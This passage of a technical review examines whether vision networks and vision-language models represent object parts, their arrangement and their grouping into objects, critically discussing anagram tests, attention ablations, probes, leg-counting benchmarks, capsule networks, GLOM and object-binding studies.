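A high CSS is strong evidence that a network uses arrangement, but a low one could have causes other than weakness on arrangement. Suppose a network names each picture correctly 49% of the time, and its success on one picture of a pair is independent of its success on the other. It will get both right about 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.49), the same as the ViT trained on labels. Its errors might come from weakness on arrangement, or from having learned from photographs, which could leave it poor at recognizing anything in black paint. The researchers reply that even networks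 with a poor CSS can name single pictures from the set, so the paint is probably not the main problem. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a network that handled the style only partly would also name some of them. Ordinary paintings in the same style would be a useful control.

Another possible weakness is that a network might learn to use only the "borders", the small patterns that form where two squares meet and aren't in either square. BagNets are a good check, because their windows can straddle a border but can't take in much more. The best of them got four pairs right, compared with about one expected from guessing. A smaller worry is that the two pictures in a pair don't show exactly the same pixels, because the researchers trim them from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which cuts strips off the outer squares. The BagNets' low scores ease both worries.

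The BagNet result doesn't mean that a network needs the whole animal, though. The largest BagNet window is 33 pixels wide, about half the width of one square. A 130-pixel window could cover four squares together, which might form a complete elephant's head, and a network with that window could do well without relating the head to the legs.

### Shape bias and configuration

Across the 86 networks, CSS has a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The shape bias here is an adjusted version that also takes accuracy into account:

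adjusted shape bias = √[S/(S + T)] × √[S/all images]

S and T are again the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. If a network's answers match the shape on 240 of 1,200 images and the texture on 560, its ordinary shape bias is 30% and its adjusted shape bias is about 24%.

Stylised training, adversarial training and passing on only the strongest responses all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on CSS. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) had already found much the same with a different measure in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They compared a network's embedding of a photograph with its embeddings of altered versions. A good representation of configuration should change little when the picture is shifted, turned or resized, and a lot when its pieces are shuffled. Their index is the average similarity after shifting, turning or resizing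 minus the similarity after shuffling, and a perfect score is 1.

| Change to the network | Effect on shape bias | Effect on the configural index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised training (ResNet-50) | +0.60 | +0.01 |
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | +0.51 | +0.08 |
| Diffusion-guided training (AlexNet) | +0.38 | +0.05 |
| Only the strongest responses | +0.47 | −0.05 |

The two scales aren't directly comparable, and networks score lower on the index for responding to rotation, even though rotation also makes objects harder for people to recognise. Still, stylised training had a large effect on shape bias but left the index at about 0.25. Two quite different tests therefore indicate that a network can learn to prefer shape over texture without getting much better at configuration.

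CSS also predicts some other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation with robustness to noise is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the object instead of the background is 0.76, compared with 0.32. Sensitivity to configuration may help with these tasks, or networks with more and better training may do well on all of these measures.

### Near and far patches

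The researchers examined how two ViTs, the DINOv2 network (CSS of 61%) and the label-trained network (CSS of 24%), combine the squares. A ViT's patches can exchange information only through attention, so blocking some of that exchange shows how much the network depends on it.

In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps, counted up, down, left or right. In the other, it could draw only on patches further away. The researchers applied the restriction to one layer at a time and left the class token free to draw on everything. They then measured how much the class token changed and how many anagram pairs the network still got right.

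Restricting DINOv2 to nearby patches changed the class token and lowered the CSS substantially, especially in the middle layers. Restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The label-trained ViT was less affected by losing distant patches. The paper concludes that interactions beyond two patches are both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score.

However, the two restrictions block very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides the picture into 256 patches, and a patch near the centre has only 13 within two steps, counting itself. The "near" condition therefore blocks about 95% of the patches and the "far" condition about 5%, so it would be surprising if they did equal damage. A fairer comparison would allow each patch 13 others chosen from far away. Many of the "far" patches also lie in the same anagram square, because two steps cover only 28 pixels, less than half the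 square's width.

Comparisons that use the same restriction throughout are more convincing. Blocking distant patches does more damage in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, and more in DINOv2 than in the label-trained ViT. To check the first finding, the researchers also blocked distant patches in every layer before a given point, or in every layer after it. In all four sizes of DINOv2, the final class token changed most when the blocked layers included the middle ones. This is evidence, which a probe alone could not provide, that DINOv2's output depends on information passed between patches in the middle layers.

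### Shared squares or a shared animal

Blocking attention works only in networks that have it. To include CNNs, the researchers compared embeddings from three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same squares but different animals, such as a wolf and its elephant anagram
- different squares and different animals, such as the wolf and an unrelated elephant
- different squares but the same animal, such as two wolves

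They measured the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. From this they calculated two quantities. The influence of the parts is the similarity of the first kind of pair minus that of the second. The influence of the category is the similarity of the two wolves minus the average for pairs of different animals. Here are two imaginary networks:

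| | Goes by parts | Goes by animal |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and its elephant anagram | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wolf and unrelated elephant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wolf and another wolf | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Influence of the parts | 0.3 | 0 |
| Influence of the category | −0.15 | 0.3 |

In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures with the same squares are the most similar. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal start to become more alike, and by the last layers, sharing squares makes no difference. In ResNet-50, shared squares count for more than a shared animal even at the last layer.

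Across all the networks, those with a higher CSS tended to be influenced less by the parts at the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and more by the category (0.80). These correlations are partly built in, because a network that names both pictures correctly can hardly treat the wolf and the elephant as the same at its last layer. The layer-by-layer results are more informative because they show where the separation begins. The relationship also held (0.94 for the category) among the DINOv2 networks, which were trained without labels, but there were only eight of them.

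### Keeping track of position

To use the arrangement of patches, a network also needs information about where each patch is. Some designs build the distance between patches into attention, rather than relying only on the standard ViT's position numbers. For example, rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on each patch's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart two patches are.

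Doshi and his colleagues compared versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16:

| Position information | CSS |
|---|---|
| Learned numbers for each position (standard) | 24% |
| Relative positions | 39% |
| RoPE | 51% |
| RoPE and learned numbers | 51% |
| Mixed RoPE | 49% |
| Mixed RoPE and learned numbers | 53% |

The last four scores differ by at most three pairs, so they are effectively equal. The gain over the standard network is much larger. If the networks were otherwise trained alike, changing how a ViT handles position more than doubles its CSS.

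This complicates the paper's main explanation, that high scores come chiefly from training that links small parts of a picture to the whole, such as self-distillation and image-text matching. Networks trained in these two ways do score highest. But a ViT with RoPE trained only on labels gets within ten points of DINOv2's 61%, so a network can score fairly high without this kind of training.

The paper also argues that filling in missing patches, as MAE does, is not enough on its own, but Li and colleagues found MAE models very sensitive to layout. The findings may differ because the anagram test used MAE models with classifiers fine-tuned on labels, and Li and colleagues found that further training on labels reduced this sensitivity.

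In *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up presented in May 2026, Doshi, Fel and colleagues separated the part of each embedding that reflects a patch's position from the part that reflects its content. In networks with a high CSS, the position part kept its geometry into deeper layers, and the content part took in more and more information from distant patches. A patch showing a dark curve could thus come to represent something like "curve at the top of a head" while the network still encoded the patch's position.

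When the researchers removed the influence of other patches in the middle layers, CSS collapsed, so the network depends on the exchange between patches. The preserved geometry has so far only been shown to correlate with high scores, and it may not be what raises them.

### Beyond nine painted animals

All the anagrams show four-limbed animals, so results may differ for other objects. In their 2018 tests, Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 relied on shape more for man-made objects than for animals, and Farahat and colleagues found that scrambling affected some categories far more than others. The diffusion model also has to generate an image that works as both animals, so the set may favour easier arrangements and leave out subtler ones, such as a small change in neck length.

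The 86 networks don't include any of the large multimodal models that people can question in words, but a different test suggests that such models can put an object together from pieces. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested people and models on objects broken into small fragments. With only 35% of the fragments left, people still named half of the objects, while most models were barely above chance. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, was almost indistinguishable from people. Models with more training data also gained more from fragments that showed the contour's direction than from dots that didn't, which suggests that they were joining the fragments into lines. But the fragments were all in their proper places, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would name both animals in an anagram.

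Anagrams test the second of the five requirements, dependence on the arrangement of the parts, more directly than silhouettes or shuffled photographs do. The researchers acknowledge that anagrams don't test whether a network represents the parts themselves. The squares cut across ears and legs. The imaginary network that compares an animal's overall outline with a stored one could get all 72 pairs right without any information about which region is the ear.

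## Testing what a model represents about parts

Researchers can test whether a network represents an ear as an ear by searching for units that respond to ears, trying to decode the word "ear" from the embeddings of the image patches that show one, or questioning the model directly if it can answer in words.

### Units that respond to parts

In a CNN, a unit is one filter together with the map of its responses across the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with a large set of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit, they kept only the positions of its strongest 0.5% of responses across the whole set. They then calculated how well these positions matched each marked concept:

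overlap = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector of the concept it overlapped most, as long as the overlap was above 4%.

Most detectors in the early layers were for colours and textures. Object and part detectors became common only in the last layers. Networks trained without labels, using the methods of 2017, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. When the researchers rotated a layer's activity onto new axes, which mixes the units together, most detectors disappeared even though the layer still contained the same information. Counting detectors can therefore miss information that several units carry jointly.

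The result also depends on which labels the dataset includes. Suppose a dog covers 10,000 pixels of a photograph, its head covers 2,000, and a unit responds to exactly the head. The unit's overlap with "dog" is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%, five times the threshold. If the dataset has labels for heads, the test classifies the unit as a head detector, because its overlap with "head" is 100%. If the dataset labels only whole dogs, the test classifies it as a dog detector.

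The same mistake is easy to make when researchers name a unit after the photographs that excite it most, because nearly every photograph of a dog includes its head. Edited photographs can settle the matter. The table shows what three imaginary units would do:

| Image | Responds to dog heads | Adds up dog parts | Responds to a whole dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | strong | strong | strong |
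| Head alone | strong | weak | weak |
| Body with the head hidden | none | moderate | moderate |
| Head and body both visible, but head attached at the tail | strong | strong | weak |

Hiding the head identifies the first unit, and moving the head distinguishes the other two. Pictures of wolf and fox heads would show whether the first unit is specific to dogs. An experimenter should also cover an area of grass the same size as the head, in case the first unit responds less to any partly covered picture.

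Researchers can also examine the connections that feed a unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a car detector in InceptionV1, the CNN that the cue-conflict study called GoogLeNet. The car unit takes input from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its response in the upper part of its view and lower it in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite. So the unit responds less to a picture with wheels above windows than to one with windows above wheels.

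This is a clear case of a CNN using the arrangement of parts, at least coarsely, even though the network's answers on the cue-conflict test mostly followed texture. But it is one unit among thousands. In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs, so labelling those units by the images that activate them most would leave out the cars.

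### Features in DINOv2

Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with units that respond to several different things. Each is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's embeddings by adding together a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers treat each pattern as a feature and work out what it represents from the images and patches that activate it.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2 and examined which ones different tasks use. The most important features for separating an object from its surroundings follow contours, including the edges of heads and limbs. Judging depth uses features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. The contour features could help a network find parts, but a feature that marks the edge of a leg doesn't necessarily represent it as a leg, or as the leg of a particular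 animal.

When a model labels images, two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet category. One is active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other, which Fel and colleagues call an "elsewhere" feature, is active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is in the picture. The elsewhere feature for rabbits therefore depends on the rabbit, even though it would look like a detector for grass or snow on a map of its activity.

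Fel and colleagues conclude that a feature may be active in one part of an image because of something in another, since attention carries information between distant patches. This makes the dog detector harder to interpret in a ViT than in a CNN with a small receptive field. A feature that is active on a dog's head may depend on the legs, so an experimenter has to edit the rest of the dog as well as the head.

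### Reading part names from patches

Vision-language models can also be used to test what is represented about parts, since their language models already have words for them. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested several such models, all with the same CLIP image network. They used 567 photographs of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses, people and sheep, with 2,840 part regions outlined and named.

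The language model receives one embedding per patch and processes these through its layers. At each layer, the researchers applied the step that normally turns the model's final embedding into its next word. This produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary for every patch. For the patches on a cat's tail, they looked up the position of "tail":

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(size of vocabulary)

A patch scores 1 if the right name for the part ranks first in a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, and about 0.8 if it ranks eighth. Each part gets the score of its best patch. The three larger models averaged 0.8 or more, so the right name was typically near the top.

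To find out where this information comes from, the researchers blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the picture. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking it only in the language model made little difference, which suggests that CLIP had already encoded most of the information in the patches. Blocking it in both networks caused a large drop. Blocking it only in CLIP caused a much smaller drop, because the language model could infer the part from the surrounding patches.

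The language model fully compensated for blocking in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers, but not for blocking in more layers. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract something the language model can't replace. Their results better support this role for the middle layers, because leaving only the first six layers intact was hardly better than blocking all 24.

CLIP's own text network did much worse at naming parts from the same image network's embeddings. A poor result with CLIP's text network is therefore weak evidence that the image embeddings lack part information.

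The scores may still overstate what the patches contain. If a patch encodes only "cat", the language model might rank "tail", "ear" and "paw" highly on every patch of the animal. The score depends only on the rank of the correct name for each region, so it can't rule this out. A useful control would be to compare the rank of "tail" on the tail with its rank on the ear. Each photograph also contains only one animal of the kind being tested, so the scores don't show whether the model represents which animal a tail belongs to.

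Even a network that finds every part may fail to put them together. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) separates the two steps using images in which lines form characters. A program draws the images, so the position, size and angle of every line are known. Researchers can therefore train a network either to find the lines in an image or to work out the characters from the correct lines.

For the second task, the researchers supplied the lines of one to three characters in random order. A network built on attention, which ViTs also use, had less than a tenth of the error of the alternatives when it had at least two layers. Doubling the width of a one-layer version, which roughly quadruples its adjustable weights, hardly helped. Attention is evidently well suited to assembling wholes from parts, but this doesn't show that a ViT trained on photographs learns to do so.

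### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Researchers can ask a model that answers questions about an object's parts directly. If they add a fifth leg to a picture of a dog and ask how many legs it has, the answer should be "five" if it depends on the visible legs.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They used an image generator to draw each animal and add the extra leg, and checked the results by hand. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, giving each model two prompts, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

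On unaltered pictures, all five models answered correctly every time. On the altered animals, their accuracy averaged 2.1%, and two of them never gave the right number. Across the full test, which also includes logos, flags, board games, optical illusions and patterned grids, accuracy was 17%, and 76% of answers were the expected wrong answer. Asking the models to check their answers helped only slightly.

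The image networks of vision-language models seem to have represented the number of legs, since probes fitted to them could recover it with 95% accuracy. Outsiders can't fit probes to the five commercial models above, so the 95% and 2% figures come from different models. A probe can also pick up traces of image editing unless the comparison pictures have been through the same editor. Even so, the gap suggests that the models fail the fifth requirement, that a model's output depends on what it represents about parts.

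Counting the sides of polygons tests much the same ability but relies less on recall. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) found that the best models they tested identified fewer than half of regular polygons correctly. On irregular polygons, GPT-4o counted the sides correctly only 7% of the time. When the researchers labeled the figure and told the model to refer to the labels, its accuracy rose to 93%. A language model presumably has no stored fact about an irregular seven-sided figure, so stored knowledge can't explain all of these errors. The labels probably helped the model keep track of which sides it had counted.

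### Newer models

Tests from 2026 show the same pattern, but the size of the failure varies widely. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models from 2025 on altered pictures from several fields, including a counting set. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The altered pictures include a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a cottage with three chimneys.

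| Test and model | Right number | Usual number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*: GPT-5 | 15.1% | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*: Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.5% | 73.7% | 6.8% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*: Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.8% | 83.2% | 2.0% |
| *CounterCount*: average of 16 models | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |

The higher scores in the last row don't necessarily mean that models have improved, because the pictures differ. In *CounterCount*, some categories were far easier than others. The models were right on 82% of altered buildings but only 20% of altered insects and other crawling creatures. They wrongly gave the usual number for 22% to 36% of pictures with something added, and for about 65% of those with something removed.

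Accuracy on normal pictures is a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind two much smaller models with downloadable weights, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

These results come mostly from models with reasoning switched off. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points. They didn't try this with the two commercial models, and none of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The best systems may therefore score much higher now.

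People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The comparison with the models somewhat favors people, because each human answer is a majority vote of 25 participants. The participants had also qualified by answering ten practice questions, six of them about altered pictures, so they had good reason to expect odd animals. But a written warning that counts might be unrealistic raised the models' accuracy by only 4.3 points, so the missing warning explains little of the gap.

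### A stored whole against visible parts

When a model answers "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged dog, it has probably recognised a dog and recalled how many legs dogs usually have. If it were just bad at counting, its errors should be spread across three, six and seven as well. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number.

A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant is classifying the whole object from a local cue, its texture. A model that gives the five-legged dog four legs makes the opposite error, because it reports the parts based on its knowledge of the whole animal.

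The animal's name in the question doesn't seem to trigger the model's recall, since accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal". Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when they kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, presumably because the animal was harder to recognise. The first result shows that the picture is enough to trigger recall. The researchers conclude from it that the knowledge itself must come from the vision side, but the number four could still be a fact the language model learned from text.

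The "whole" that overrides the visible legs may be only the category "dog" and the stored fact that dogs have four legs. A network could recognize a dog from its fur alone and make the same mistake. Answering "four" is therefore evidence that stored knowledge outweighs the visible parts, but not that the model represents how the dog's parts are arranged.

Part of the remedy may be to make models use information they already have. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the relevant parts received about 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Strengthening attention to these parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. This gain is a best case, because it uses the best of 12 settings tried for each model.

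Training on the task helps more but doesn't carry over well. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, with smaller and less consistent gains on the other subjects. The evidence conflicts on whether examples in the prompt also help. Vo and colleagues found that showing models other altered animals first didn't help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion.

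Image generators have a similar weakness, so these tests take a lot of work to build. When Vo and colleagues asked a generator for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

### Networks built to represent part-whole trees

Some researchers have tried to build the relation between parts and wholes into the network. The best-known attempt is the capsule network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017). A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

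Each part capsule uses its vector to predict the vector of every whole it might belong to:

prediction = W × part

where W is a matrix learned for that pair of part and whole. A nose predicts a face of a certain size at a certain angle, and so does a mouth. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens the connections from both parts to the face capsule, then repeats the comparison a few times. If the mouth is on the forehead, the predictions disagree and the face capsule responds weakly. On paper, this meets the second and fourth requirements together.

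Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits, but CNNs and ViTs have since largely displaced them. Levi and van der Wilk point out that researchers usually trained capsule networks only to label images, which doesn't show whether the networks had learned a hierarchy of parts. They tested the original capsule design on SynDaCaTE, a synthetic dataset of characters made of lines. When the capsule network had to label characters directly from images, it needed far more training examples than a modern CNN. They then gave both networks the internal activity of another CNN trained to find the lines. Both improved greatly and performed about equally well.

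The capsule network's main difficulty was finding the parts, a step largely assumed in its design. Once it had them, it recognised the whole no better than an ordinary CNN, although this was supposed to be its strength. The result covers one early capsule design and very simple images, but Levi and van der Wilk know of no earlier evidence that capsule networks learn part-whole hierarchies efficiently.

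Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of capsules, proposed a different scheme, GLOM, in *How to Represent Part-Whole Hierarchies in a Neural Network* (2021). He presented it as an idea, without a working system. Every location in the image has a stack of vectors, one for each level of the tree. At a location on the front wolf's ear, the lowest vector might stand for the ear, the next for the head and the next for the wolf. Locations exchange information until those that belong to the same thing have nearly the same vector at that level. The ear, muzzle and tail would then share a vector at the level of the wolf but not at the level of parts, and the second wolf would have a different wolf-level vector. The network therefore doesn't need a separate capsule for each possible whole.

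Modi and Rawat try to turn this into a working network in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (2026). They argue that capsules fail partly because they have to assign each part to one of all the possible wholes, and errors in these assignments build up from layer to layer. Their network instead computes a vector for the whole at every location, then compares these vectors to find which locations belong together. One network passes information from parts to wholes and another passes it back. This repeats until the levels settle into a fixed relation.

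Their demonstration divides pictures of faces into parts at five levels of detail. The finest level has 11 classes, including left eye, right eye, nose and upper lip. The eyes merge at the second level, join the eyebrows to form the upper face at the third, and become part of a single face at the fourth. The fifth level has only face and background.

The pictures show that the network can divide faces it hadn't seen into plausible parts. But it learned all five levels from labels, and the tree is the same for every face. An ordinary network that labelled each pixel with one of the 11 finest classes could produce the same five maps by merging its labels according to a fixed list. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the network works out the tree from the image, as GLOM is meant to do.

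Modi and Rawat also report experiments with a few vectors and no images, in which part vectors settle at right angles to the vector for the whole. They acknowledge the objection that random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and reply that a network could learn other angles if someone specified them. That reply doesn't explain what the right angles in their experiments show. They say their network can learn from a single training example and reach competitive accuracy, but leave the measurements to a later paper.

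## Testing whether a model groups the patches of one object

GLOM would give each object its own vector. An ordinary ViT has no built-in object vectors, but it might still learn which patches belong together, because attention lets a patch on one wolf's ear draw mainly on other patches of the same wolf.

### Two red cars

Suppose a photograph shows two identical red cars. A list of its features would include "red", "door" and "wheel", but wouldn't show which door belongs with which wheel. The binding problem is the problem of working out which features belong to the same object. It also arises with simpler features. A red square and a blue circle have the same colours and shapes as a blue square and a red circle, so to tell these pairs apart, a network has to represent which colour goes with which shape.

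People usually group an object's features without effort, but they make mistakes when their attention is overloaded. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw "illusory conjunctions", objects that wrongly combined features from different objects. One explanation, feature integration theory, is that the visual system first registers features across the whole scene, then binds them by attending to one place at a time.

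Identical cars are the hardest case for a ViT. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two patches had the same pixels and the same position numbers, attention would treat them the same way and their embeddings would stay identical. A ViT can therefore tell the matching doors of two identical cars apart only by using position.

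### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues trained probes that take the embeddings of two patches, x and y, and estimate the probability p that both lie on the same object. The training images came from ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The two main forms were

linear: p = σ(w·x + w·y + b)

quadratic: p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and the probe learns w, W and b. The linear probe gives each patch its own score and adds the two scores. The quadratic probe multiplies numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other, so its result can depend on how well the two match.

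Suppose each embedding were a single number, 1 for the first car and −1 for the second. Multiplying the numbers gives 1 for two patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars, which solves the task. A linear probe, which adds a contribution from each patch and checks whether the total is high enough, can't solve even this case. If the total is high enough for two patches of the first car and for two patches of the second, it is also high enough for a mixed pair, whose total is halfway between. The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one, as this example would lead us to expect. The researchers take the gap as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form, but it may mostly reflect the linear probe's limits.

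Comparing the quadratic probe with two other probes is more informative. A class probe predicts each patch's category separately, then checks whether the categories match. It would group the two red cars together, so if it did as well as the quadratic probe, the embeddings might encode only the category "car". An identity probe assigns each patch to a numbered object, then checks whether the numbers match. It would do well if each patch's embedding contained a readable label for its object, such as "car 1".

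In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe beat both from the middle layers onwards, so the embeddings contain more than the category. The information also seems to lie in the relation between patches rather than in a label on each one. This is less certain, because objects in a picture are numbered arbitrarily, which makes an identity probe harder to train.

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the quadratic probe's accuracy at each network's best layer.

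| Network | Accuracy | Gain over 72.6% | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points | 0.77 |
| ViT-Large trained on labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP (ViT-Large) | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| MAE (ViT-Large) | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

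DINOv2-Large and the last three networks have similar architectures, so the differences between them probably come from training. MAE scores even lower than the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got by applying a single threshold to the difference between two patches' embeddings. This low score seems to conflict with the Gestalt-like activity that other researchers found in MAE models.

The average also includes many easy pairs, such as a patch of sky and a patch of road. A probe could classify most of these pairs correctly and still confuse the two cars.

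### Where the cars merge

To test harder cases, the researchers made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, and tracked the probe's scores through the layers of DINOv2-Large. In the early layers, pairs of patches with similar surfaces scored high, whether they came from a car or the boat. In the middle layers, the high-scoring pairs were mostly from the same object. In later layers, the probe increasingly grouped all the red cars together, and by the last layer many pairs of patches from the two identical cars scored close to 1.

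Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate individual objects, then discards it in favour of category. Their evidence is that a probe for each patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Discarding position would suit a network whose final output depends mainly on what is in the picture.

They also compared four identical cars in one picture. They subtracted the embedding of each patch on the first car from the embeddings of the matching patches on the other three. The differences formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each of the other cars. They interpret these clusters as a compact code for individual objects. But each car was in a different place, so a code for position alone could produce the same clusters.

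### Scrambling the binding signal

If the network uses the binding signal, scrambling it should worsen the network's performance. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, the researchers used the trained probe to identify the part of each embedding that carries this signal. They shuffled these parts among the patches of the picture, then trained new classifiers on the network's output to outline either categories or individual objects. In a second experiment, they moved each patch's binding part towards the average for its object, calculated using the human outlines.

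| Change at layer 18 | Categories (overlap with human outlines) | Individual objects (overlap) | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | not measured |

Shuffling reduced the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for categories by about a ninth, as would be expected if the signal mainly distinguishes individual objects. Training loss also rose, which suggests that the signal helps with the task DINO was trained on.

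The evidence is limited, however, because shuffling any equally large part of the embeddings might do similar damage, and the experiment has no such comparison. Li and colleagues state that they haven't established a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. They also didn't test whether the signal affects how a network labels a picture.

### Binding weakens with distance

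Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answers change with distance. He trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then looked only at pairs from the same object. The results fitted the curve

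P = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

where P is the probability that the probe groups the two patches and d is the distance between them, measured in patches. The first term fades with distance. It falls to 37% of its starting value, a, after a distance of λ. The second term, c, is a floor that remains at any distance.

For DINOv3 on COCO, another set of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The nearest pairs had a P of 0.69. Singal doesn't give a, but if these pairs were two patches apart on average, a would be about 0.37. The formula then gives:

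| Distance | Fading part | Floor | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patches | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 5.5 patches | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 11 patches | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 16.5 patches | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

This agrees well with the measured value of 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fall with distance also appeared in CLIP and with three kinds of probe, although its size varied with the probe. MAE's binding signal was too close to chance for the measurement to be very informative.

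Distance also explains why the probe does worse on large objects. On ADE20K, it correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs from objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% from objects that covered 64 or more. Large objects contain more distant pairs, and when Singal compared pairs at the same distance, object size made little difference.

The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two neighbouring objects of the same category, such as two cars, than at separating neighbouring objects of different categories. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove the gap. The gap was about twice as large as the one for a simple measure of how similar the two embeddings are, so the trained probe doesn't just respond to similar appearance.

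He also tested pairs with one patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, and the other on the whole mug. The probe grouped these as often as two patches from the whole. A network that represents whole objects should give this result, but the probe learned from outlines of whole objects, so its training rewarded ignoring the boundary between handle and mug. The result doesn't show that the network represents the handle as a part.

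### Bound objects, or neighbours of one category?

The network may represent individual objects, with some errors. Or it may represent only which patches are near each other and which share a category, and these two cues together may usually be enough to pick out an object. Singal favours the second reading, and takes the fading term as the nearness cue and the floor as the category cue.

The second reading explains the failures better. A network that represented the front wolf as one object should group its nose with its tail, however far apart they are, and should separate its tail from the other wolf's adjacent ear. The probe is weakest in these two situations. The floor of 0.43 isn't evidence of binding without the rate for distant patches on different objects, because a probe with no information, trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, might group about half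 of them.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a test that neither cue can solve. It compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category in the same picture, matching the offset between patches. For example, if one patch of a wolf is three patches across and one down from another, the matching pair has the same offset but comes from two different wolves. This matching reduces how often distance alone gives the right order from 79% to 50%, the same as guessing.

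The researchers measured the similarity of the patches' embeddings directly, without training a probe, and also examined the attention heads. Each layer of a ViT has several heads, and each head computes its own three lists of numbers for every patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares one patch's query with every patch's key, and uses the results to weight an average of the patches' values. The researchers chose the best head on one set of photographs and tested it on others. The table shows how often a random pair of patches from one object scored higher than a random pair from two objects, on 1,414 COCO photographs.

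| Network (Base size) | Similarity of embeddings | Attention between the patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57% | 74% |
| DINOv3 | 60% | 77% |
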